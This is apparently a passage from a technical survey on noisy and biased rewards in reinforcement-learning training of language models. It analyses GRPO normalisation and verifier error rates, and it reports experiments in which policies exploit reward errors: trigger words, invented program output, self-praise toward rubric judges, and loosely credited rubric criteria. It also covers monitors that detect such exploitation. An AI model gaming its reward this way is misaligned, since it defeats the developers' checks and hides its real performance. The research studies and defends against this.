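| 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The last column shows the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. Before the division, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.13 in every row. GRPO then scales the rewards so that the advantages have a standard deviation of 1, whether the rewards differ because of the rollouts' quality or only because of the judge's errors. A group of rollouts of nearly equal quality therefore has as much influence on the policy as a group with real differences.

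Rubric rewards are particularly prone to this because they can take fractional values. Suppose eight rollouts all pass the same nine of ten equally weighted criteria, and the judge mistakenly passes one rollout on the tenth. That rollout gets a reward of 1.0 and the others get 0.9. After the division, its advantage is 2.65 and theirs is −0.38. The advantages would be the same if that rollout had passed all ten criteria and the others none. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves more generally that when a reward averages the votes of n people, the division can, in the worst case, amplify one vote n-fold. One of its training runs diverged under this kind of reward, but a similar run on another model was stable once the method also controlled the length of the output.

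With pass-or-fail rewards, the problem is milder. The standard deviation for k passes among G rollouts is √(k(G − k))/G, which in a group of eight ranges only from 0.33 to 0.50 unless all verdicts are the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how three common training methods treat this number differently. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that a uniform group isn't scaled by its own standard deviation.

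*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the division by training Llama 3.1 8B with and without it on scores from a reward model. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 57.0% to 61.2% and its score for creative writing on Arena-Hard from 61.1% to 68.1%. The division made little difference for mathematics with exact answers, as expected if noise caused the differences on the other tasks. But removing it also changes the size of the updates and the relative weight of each task prompt, and the experiment didn't measure how noisy the reward model was.

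Developers can also skip groups that would produce only small updates. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group's update is largest when its rewards vary most. The method samples a few rollouts for each mathematics problem and continues only if between 12.5% and 75% are correct. It matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy with up to 1.9 times fewer rollouts. With a noisy judge, however, selecting groups by variance has the same weakness as weighting criteria by variance. In the third row of the table above, 78% of the observed variance is error, so a developer should subtract an estimate of the error variance before selecting groups.

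### Errors that reverse the direction of learning

So far, the errors have had a mean of zero whatever the quality of the response. A pass-or-fail judge usually makes errors of another kind, because a wrong response can only receive too high a reward and a correct one only too low a reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what such errors do to GRPO. They assume that a response is either correct or wrong, and that a verifier (any checker that returns 1 or 0) accepts correct responses at one rate and wrong responses at another. The difference between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate is Youden's index:

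J = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong response. Correct responses have an average reward of TPR and wrong ones an average of FPR. Subtracting the group mean leaves the difference between them unchanged, so after dividing by the standard deviation s(p), the average advantages differ by J/s(p). The policy's parameter for choosing between a correct and a wrong response moves in proportion to this difference, multiplied by p(1 − p), because the policy has to produce both kinds of response to compare them. Converting the parameter back into a probability adds another factor of p(1 − p). With a learning rate of η, the result is:

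dp/dt = −η (J / s(p)) [p(1 − p)]²

The right side has a minus sign, and everything else on it except J is positive, so the policy makes fewer errors over time if J is positive and more if J is negative. If J is zero, the policy only drifts. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise with a positive J affects the rate of learning but not its "fate", and they estimate that learning takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

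That estimate is too optimistic for the later part of training. We calculate from their equation that, with false-positive and false-negative rates of 25% each, going from 50% wrong responses to 10% takes 2.4 times as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Going from 10% to 1% takes almost six times as many. The reason is again the falling reliability. For this verifier, the signal is the difference between average rewards of TPR and FPR, so:

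Eρ² = J² p(1 − p) / s(p)²

The reliability is 0.25 when 50% of responses are wrong, 0.11 when 10% are, and 0.01 when 1% are. Noise slows the dynamics the equation describes, multiplying their speed by exactly the square root of the reliability.

Because the formula contains J², a verifier with a J of −0.5 has the same reliability as one with a J of 0.5 if their rewards have the same variance. A G-study that only compares a judge with itself therefore can't show whether J is positive or negative. Finding the sign requires gold verdicts.

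To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and flipped the unit test results at random. They trained for 1,410 steps with eight rollouts per problem and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
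| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts. The claim that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy remains untested, because the policies still differed when training stopped. The collapse at a J of −0.1 was much larger than expected from such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues mention that the failing policies may have written longer responses, which received a reward of zero if they exceeded the length limit.

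The two verifiers with a J of 0.3 show why J alone doesn't determine the speed. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are more harmful than false negatives. At the untrained model's success rate, the verifier that rejects 70% of correct programs has a reliability of 0.27, while the one that accepts 70% of wrong programs has a reliability of only 0.05. Most programs are wrong at this stage, so false passes greatly outnumber true ones. Once most programs are correct, the order reverses, and false negatives become the more harmful error. (Both figures treat all problems as equally hard, which they aren't.)

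The theory also assumes that the policy can move any distance from its starting point. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that under such a penalty, noise also lowers the final accuracy, because the penalty balances a weaker signal sooner. Rad and colleagues likewise find that the penalty leads to an intermediate final accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the penalty's strength. We applied El Mansouri and colleagues' formula to a policy that starts at 50% correct, with both error rates at 25%. At a penalty strength of 1, the policy settles at 74%, compared with almost 100% without noise. At a strength of 0.1, it still exceeds 99.9% with noise.

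### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, simple arithmetic can remove the average error. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each observed reward r with:

r̂ = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Here FNR is the false-negative rate, so the denominator is J. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14. The reward then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones.

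Correcting the rewards has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because shifting or rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation, which they obtain by subtracting the variance due to flipped rewards. With Dr. GRPO, they use the corrected rewards directly.

To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training data, about 1,500 mathematics problems with known solutions, and made half of the solutions wrong by changing their numbers. One reward model accepted 2% of the wrong solutions and rejected 39% of the correct ones. Using the correction with this model and Dr. GRPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.5% to 59.2%. Three other combinations of policy and reward model gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points, and scores on two programming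 tests rose by 0.1 and 1.5 points.

It isn't clear that these gains come from removing errors. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same two error rates for every problem, so with Dr. GRPO the correction multiplies all advantages by the same number, 1/J. This increases the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty but adds no information about which responses are correct. In a test with artificial noise, Llama reached 71.0% with the correction but only 65.7% when trained on perfect rewards, which suggests that stronger updates helped by themselves. Chance may also have contributed to the gains. Changing only the rewards in ordinary GRPO should have no effect, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other, while the full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points.

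For a rubric reward, a developer would need gold verdicts on the policy's own responses, since a judge may notice an altered number more easily than a mistake the policy makes naturally. The correction also assumes, as Rad and colleagues do, that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong response. This is the assumption that a policy in training is most likely to violate.

### Errors that average out and errors that recur

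Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses, every wrong response of one particular kind, and 10% of all other wrong responses. If this kind makes up 5% of all wrong responses, J is 0.9 − 0.145 = 0.755, which looks very good. Correct responses may become more common at first. But the policy with the highest expected reward always gives this kind of wrong response, because it earns 1.0 while a correct response earns 0.9 on average.

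To describe such cases, we can split the reward into three parts:

reward = quality + stable error + run noise

Run noise differs each time the judge scores a response and has a mean of zero, so it cancels over many updates. Stable error is the same every time the judge scores a given response. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that policy-gradient methods maximize the expected value of the reward they receive. That expected value is quality plus stable error. More rollouts, more updates or repeated runs of the judge make the estimate of this sum more precise but don't remove the error. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about a judge that sets the weight given to each traveler. Averaging many runs yields the judge's average weights, which may still differ from the weights the developer wanted.

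Whether a variance component behaves like run noise depends on what the developer holds fixed during training.

| Component | Recurs during training? | What the policy could learn in the fever example |
|---|---|---|
| Run noise | No | Nothing |
| Response-by-judge, σ²(rj) | Yes, with one judge | To write long answers, if this judge prefers them |
| Response-by-judge-by-criterion, σ²(rjc) | Yes, with one judge | To hint vaguely at warning signs, if this judge accepts that |
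| Response-by-wording, σ²(rv) | Yes, with one set of instructions | To use phrases that resemble the judge's instructions |
| Response-by-criterion, σ²(rc) | Yes, with one rubric | To meet the listed criteria and neglect everything else |
| Response, σ²(r) | Yes, with any choice of judges | To show features that all admissible judges wrongly reward |

In the invented example, the error variance of 0.0175 includes only 0.0015 of run noise. The other 0.016, or 91%, comes from interactions that recur if the developer uses the same judge and the same ten criteria throughout. The last component in the table is the hardest to detect because a G-study counts it as signal.

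Drawing a new judge or a new set of criteria for each group would make their peculiarities change from update to update. The policy would then maximize the average reward over the pool, but its updates would vary more. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) describes this trade-off for a system that trains a judge and a rubric writer in turn. The variance of the rubric writer's updates comes partly from the judge's uncertain verdicts and partly from differences between rubrics. Reusing one rubric while the judge learns removes the second part, but the judge then learns from that rubric's particular faults.

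A stable error affects what the policy learns only if the error depends on something the policy can reproduce. If the judge misreads one unusual sentence and the policy never writes anything similar again, the error has the same effect as run noise. If the judge misreads every sentence of that type, the policy can learn to write more of them. Storing the judge's scores doesn't solve this problem. *Learning to Present* stores each score so that identical slides always receive the same reward, which removes the variation between runs but preserves any error in the first run.

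### Why high scores favor overrated responses

A response can have a high reward because it is good or because the judge overrated it, and the highest rewards in a group usually have both causes. If quality and errors are normally distributed, Eρ² is the expected share of a response's lead over the group mean that comes from real quality. In a group of 16 with a true variance of 0.020, the top reward is on average 0.34 above the mean, of which 0.18 is real and 0.16 is error. With a true variance of 0.005, the lead is 0.26, of which only 0.06 is real.

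If the error is run noise, the overrated response will probably score lower next time, and later updates correct the mistake. If the error is stable, the response scores just as high next time, and training keeps making it more likely. A simple model shows how quickly this adds up. Rad and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection, in which a type of response spreads in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. In the version of their model with a KL-limited step, the rates of change are:

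change in average quality ∝ Var(quality) + Cov(quality, stable error)

change in average stable error ∝ Var(stable error) + Cov(quality, stable error)

If quality and stable error are uncorrelated, each grows in proportion to its own variance. In the invented example with random criteria, these variances are 0.020 and 0.016, so 56% of the initial rise in reward would be a real improvement. If the variance of quality falls to 0.005 and that of stable error stays the same, the share drops to 24%. A policy can therefore improve at first and later gain reward mainly from the judge's mistakes. If the covariance between quality and stable error is negative and larger in size than the variance of quality, quality falls while the reward rises. This could happen if a judge favors long answers and the long answers are worse. The percentages are only illustrative, because in the model the policy can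 change the probability of each response separately, whereas a real policy changes the probabilities of many similar responses together.

### Errors that today's rollouts do not show

A G-study can measure a stable error only to the extent that the error varies among the study's rollouts. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 to the reward when a rollout ends with a certain phrase, and one in a thousand rollouts ends with it.

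| Share of rollouts with the phrase | Average inflation of the reward | Variance due to the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

At the start, the phrase adds 0.00025 to the variance, far less than the 0.005 from the response-by-judge interaction. A study with 50 rollouts has a 95% chance of containing no example of it. Rollouts that contain the phrase get a large advantage, so training will make it more common. By the time every rollout contains it, it adds no variance, but all rewards are too high by 0.5. A reliability study on early rollouts therefore can't set an upper limit on the errors that a later policy will exploit, and a study on late rollouts can miss errors that the policy has already exploited fully.

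Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for the data that training produces. They study a fixed verifier that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones. The rewards, probabilities and updates would be the same if those wrong responses were correct, so no method that relies only on this record can detect the accepted errors. They also derive when such errors become a larger share of the accepted responses. The share tends to grow if it is already large, because frequent errors contribute more to each update. It also grows if the changes that make rejected responses less likely happen to favor accepted errors over correct responses. In a small simulation, accuracy rose when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell throughout the recorded period at 50%.

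They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had the last two digits right but contained errors in the others. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The verifier is deterministic, so it has no run noise. It never rejects a correct response, so J can't be negative. If the policy began with the same mixture as the examples used to prepare it (30% correct, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected), J was 0.57. The rule of Rad and colleagues would predict improvement, but it doesn't apply here because the verifier accepts some kinds of wrong response every time and others never.

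The result changed when Moya and colleagues checked accepted responses against the correct answer. They used these audits to adjust the updates so that accepted errors became less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The task had one obvious shortcut, which is easy to find with a random audit. Audits of a rubric reward would have to find rarer and more varied errors and continue during training, since the policy's mistakes change as it learns.

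## Training experiments with deliberately planted reward errors

Researchers can see how a reward error affects a policy by starting with an exact checker and adding the error themselves, because they then know both the reward each response received and the correct one. In these experiments, random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a response can trigger sometimes stopped learning early or made the policy lose the skill it was being trained on.

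### Errors in marking arithmetic

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. Each run added one kind of error to the verifier. Random errors made it accept a fixed share of wrong answers or reject a fixed share of correct ones. Systematic errors depended on the format of the response, how close the answer was to the correct one, or whether a certain word appeared. Training lasted 500 steps with four rollouts per problem and used DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards groups of rollouts with equal rewards. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved after training.

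| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
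| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues classify the runs with random errors as delayed, meaning the policy eventually performs about as well as it would with clean training. This description fits Qwen better than OLMo, which was still 13.5 points behind clean training at the end when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers.

Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed learning, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected answers with the formula marker, the policies stopped using the marker and then learned normally. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, because a response that avoids a false rejection still earns a reward only if it is correct.

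False positives remove that requirement. When the verifier accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. All four rollouts then usually got the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues also halved the accepted interval, keeping only the part above or below the correct answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the policy toward answers that were too high or too low.

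### Why one word stalls learning and another destroys it

A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly went on to do the sum properly. A policy rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. The two words brought different behavior with them, and Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t

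Here A* is the advantage under the exact verifier. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger are better than other responses to the same problem, and negative if they are worse. To test the effect of C(t), the researchers trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases, with the verifier accepting any response that contained the phrase. They published details for four of these models.

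| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The first two phrases are part of correct working. They became more common along with it, and accuracy reached a plateau once nearly every response earned the reward. The last two have almost the same negative conditional advantage, but only the more frequent one caused a collapse, in which the model repeated its instructions instead of answering. The rarer one, "Let me verify", disappeared as the policy learned to solve the problems.

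Gupta and Joshi, who synthesize 58 studies of verifier errors, describe the loss of accuracy as following the product of conditional advantage and initial frequency. The four examples don't fit a simple product. The product for "let me verify" is −0.008, between −0.017 for "reason step by" and 0.011 for "add the first", yet "let me verify" led to higher accuracy than either. Egashira and colleagues treat the two factors separately, which fits better. A harmful phrase has to be frequent at the start to spread, while a phrase that accompanies correct answers can spread even if it is initially rare.

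How reliably the trigger works also matters. When the verifier rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the policy learned almost normally. This is probably because a wrong answer with the trigger then earns 0.8 or 0.5 on average, less than the 0.9 or so that a policy earns once it has learned the arithmetic. At 100%, a wrong answer with the trigger earns more than that policy does.

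Using the exact verifier once every ten steps turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it every second step. The policies usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

These results come from yes-or-no rewards on one arithmetic task, with triggers that a program can detect. A shorter run with OLMo3-32B showed the same pattern, so the pattern isn't limited to the smallest models. But a trigger's effect depends on what the policy tends to write. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. Errors can also interact: when the verifier both rejected English and rewarded "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese and never exploited the English word, while OLMo collapsed.

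### Flipping whole groups or single responses

Random errors can also differ in structure. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on short Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests passed, much like a score on a rubric with three criteria. They flipped 10% of the test results in every noisy run but varied which results flipped together.

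| Results that flip together | Qwen3 8B, best reward | GLM4 9B, best reward |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for all 16 rollouts in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for all rollouts in a group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests for one rollout | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reward flips across a whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while flips within single rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, but the difference appeared in both models.

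Group centring explains only part of this. It cancels an error that adds the same amount to every reward, but a flip turns each reward r into 1 − r. Subtracting the group mean removes the 1 and leaves the minus sign, so all the advantages in the group reverse. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is:

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At 10%, the correct groups outweigh the reversed ones and 80% of the average signal remains.

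The two kinds of flip differ most when the rollouts in a group are alike. If all 16 rollouts are correct, flipping the whole group gives them all a reward of zero, and centring removes the error. Flipping only one gives that rollout an advantage of −3.9, even though it is as correct as the others. If each reward has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, we calculate that 81% of such groups would get at least one false difference in reward. These groups become more common as the policy improves.

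The same effect appears in the reliability within a group. For pass-or-fail rewards with 10% flips, we calculate an Eρ² of 0.64 for both group flips and single-response flips when half the responses are correct. When 90% are correct, Eρ² stays at 0.64 with group flips but falls to 0.39 with single-response flips. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results.

Even group-level errors with equal rates can affect training differently. In the main experiment, one random draw decides whether to reverse a whole group. In a second version, one draw decides whether to turn all passes into fails, and another whether to turn all fails into passes. If only one of the two happens, every rollout gets the same reward and the group has no effect on training. At an error rate of 40%, the first version reverses 40% of groups, while the second reverses 16% and leaves 48% with no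 effect. The average advantage shrinks to 20% of its clean value in both, but its variance is half as large in the second. At this error rate, the best reward was 0.817 in the first version and 0.851 in the second. At 50%, it was 0.599 in the first and 0.781 in the second. The second version had only one training seed, so these gaps are uncertain.

### How much random noise a policy tolerates

Plesner and colleagues also increased the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. Late in training, the average reward was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at a rate of 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. At 50%, it was 0.355 and varied widely between runs. Given the margin of error, the loss at 20% could still be almost 3 points.

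Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found similar tolerance in mathematics. They flipped the rewards of all rollouts for a random share of questions. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. Training failed at 50%, where the reward contains no information about correctness. They argue that flipping the rewards of single responses would matter little, but they report no experiment on this, and the results of Plesner and colleagues suggest otherwise. The training methods also differ, because Lv and colleagues used PPO, which replaces the group mean with a second network's prediction of the expected reward.

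Noise tolerance depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate in the same experiments. The accuracy measure J is 0.4 at that rate, well above the threshold of zero at which Rad and colleagues expect learning to reverse. Noise may not be the only cause, since Llama can be unstable with exact rewards too. In the clean runs by Plesner and colleagues, its reward fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links tolerance to how well a model already suits the task. Qwen2.5-7B coped with noisy rewards in mathematics and Llama did not, but neither benefited from them on difficult logic problems.

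High scores on MATH-500 are also weak evidence that a policy learned from the correct part of a noisy reward. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen for phrases such as "First, I need to" without checking answers, and its accuracy still peaked at 70.2%. Accuracy later fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it reached its length limit, so the reward acted as a systematic error that the policy overexploited.

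Some of the test problems may have been in the training data. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used newly generated calculations, the same Qwen model improved steadily with correct rewards but gained little from random or wrong ones. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis use a Qwen model.

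Plesner and colleagues also redrew the flips each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed rewards on one pass usually had correct rewards on the next. A wrong answer key, by contrast, causes the same error every time. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were.

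### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted errors in a reward closer to the one in the fever example. One judge scored each response against a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 if the response had a specific irrelevant feature, such as praise of its own quality. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They tested four biases on each dataset, one per run, and the policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs.

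They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones, and below 1 if less common. The last column shows the final score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, or on HealthBench.

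| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

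Without a planted bias, training raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All three biases on VerInstruct left the policy worse than before training. On HealthBench, two of the biases removed most of the gain, and self-praise lowered the score below its starting value.

Features that tended to appear in good responses spread early, as in the arithmetic experiments. Self-praise tended to appear in poor responses and took much longer to spread, but it did the most damage in both datasets. Each setting was run once, so this pattern needs further testing. The policy never exploited two of the biases, blessing phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features, so it might have exploited them in a longer run.

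A policy also has to be able to produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. The format was the only feature that spread slowly after exploitation began, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast it spread.

Because Wang and colleagues knew when each exploit began, they could test whether an AI agent could find the exploit and its starting point from the training logs. The agent saw the task prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late responses, looked for a feature that had become more common, and narrowed down when the increase began. The best version found all six exploits, and its estimates of their starting points were off by 20 steps on average, with most of the error in one run. Two simpler monitors that checked steps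 separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained an exploit, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the methods raise false alarms.

### Equal error variance, different outcomes

Training can depend on which responses receive errors, but an error variance measures only how large the errors are on average. Among the verifiers that Egashira and colleagues tested on OLMo, one accepted 20% of wrong answers at random, and another accepted every response containing "reason step by". From the phrase's initial frequency, we calculate that the second verifier accepted at most 15% of wrong answers at the start, so it was initially the more accurate of the two. It also always gave the same response the same reward, so its reliability over repeated runs was 1.00. We calculate a reliability of about 0.39 for the random verifier, assuming all problems are equally hard. Yet the policy trained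 with the random verifier ended with an accuracy of 90%, while the policy trained with the phrase verifier ended at 2%.

The policy could learn to repeat only the phrase. Neither a single reliability number nor the verifier's accuracy at the start of training can show this difference. If some judges in a crossed study did not reward the phrase, its effect would appear in the response-by-judge component, but that component would also include disagreements that the policy cannot exploit.

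A developer who suspects a particular feature can calculate its frequency and conditional advantage from rollouts with gold verdicts. They would need to update both regularly during training, because errors can become common within about 50 steps, as the accepted near misses did.

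## Training runs with real judges

When researchers plant errors in a reward, they know which scores are wrong. In an ordinary training run, the errors come from the judge itself, and there is usually no exact checker to identify them. Researchers therefore have stronger judges score the same responses and treat any differences as the original judge's errors. This lets them study realistic rubrics, but their conclusions depend on how good the stronger judges are.

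### A weak and a strong training judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the rubrics and settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked responses against the same criteria.

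The middle three columns of the table compare each training judge with the panel's majority on responses from the untrained policy, as percentages of all verdicts. The last column describes the training runs.

| Training judge | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 | Rose from 63% to 75% |
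| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | Between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 | Between 19% and 28% |

A new credit is a criterion that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but did not mark as met 25 steps earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues call it wrong if all three panel judges reject it. Under the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent gains late in training were wrong by this definition. Under the strong judge, the share of new credits that were wrong showed no upward trend. In medical runs with the weak judge, that share rose by nearly the same amount for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as for the one with 7 billion.

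The wrong share can rise without exploitation, because the policy writes new responses at each checkpoint and some verdicts change from no to yes by chance. These chance changes make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. The rewards are clearer evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. The HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Each setting had only one training run.

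This decline is hard to explain with the accuracy measure J, the difference between a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. The panel found that the untrained medical policy met about 29% of the criteria. We calculate from this that J was roughly 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B. Under Rad and colleagues' rule, training with either judge should have improved the policy, though at different speeds. That rule assumes fixed error rates, but the policy learned to write responses on which the weak judge made more errors.

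A G-study of GPT-4o mini alone would have missed these errors. A study before training that included the panel judges would have shown disagreement on about one verdict in six in medicine and one in four in science. That would have been enough to prefer the stronger judge, but not to predict how much the errors would grow.

### Three ways of crediting too much

To find out what went wrong, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

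- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might ask for warning signs and what to do about them, and the response only lists the signs.
- In 35%, the judge credited something that the response left unstated. "Follow the dosing table on the package" might pass as advice to dose by weight.
- In 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting general advice about fever medicine where the criterion asks for a particular fact.

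The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. This similarity matters for a G-study that compares the two judges, because any error they both make on the same response counts as signal. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements might reduce the first type of error, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

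The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, on answers by older GPT-4 models. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails so that the more common verdict does not dominate. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o mini, the weak one, scored 76.3 and 74.5. By this measure the strong judge is as good as the panel that corrects it, so some of its "wrong" credits may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge's larger disagreement with the panel is more likely to reflect its own errors.

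A developer who can't afford a panel may be able to use the policy itself as a warning system. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the policy's instructions, sampled responses, and calculated how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each of the four runs, the difference had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the difference was smallest within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The calculation depends on the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

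### Requirements that the rubric leaves out

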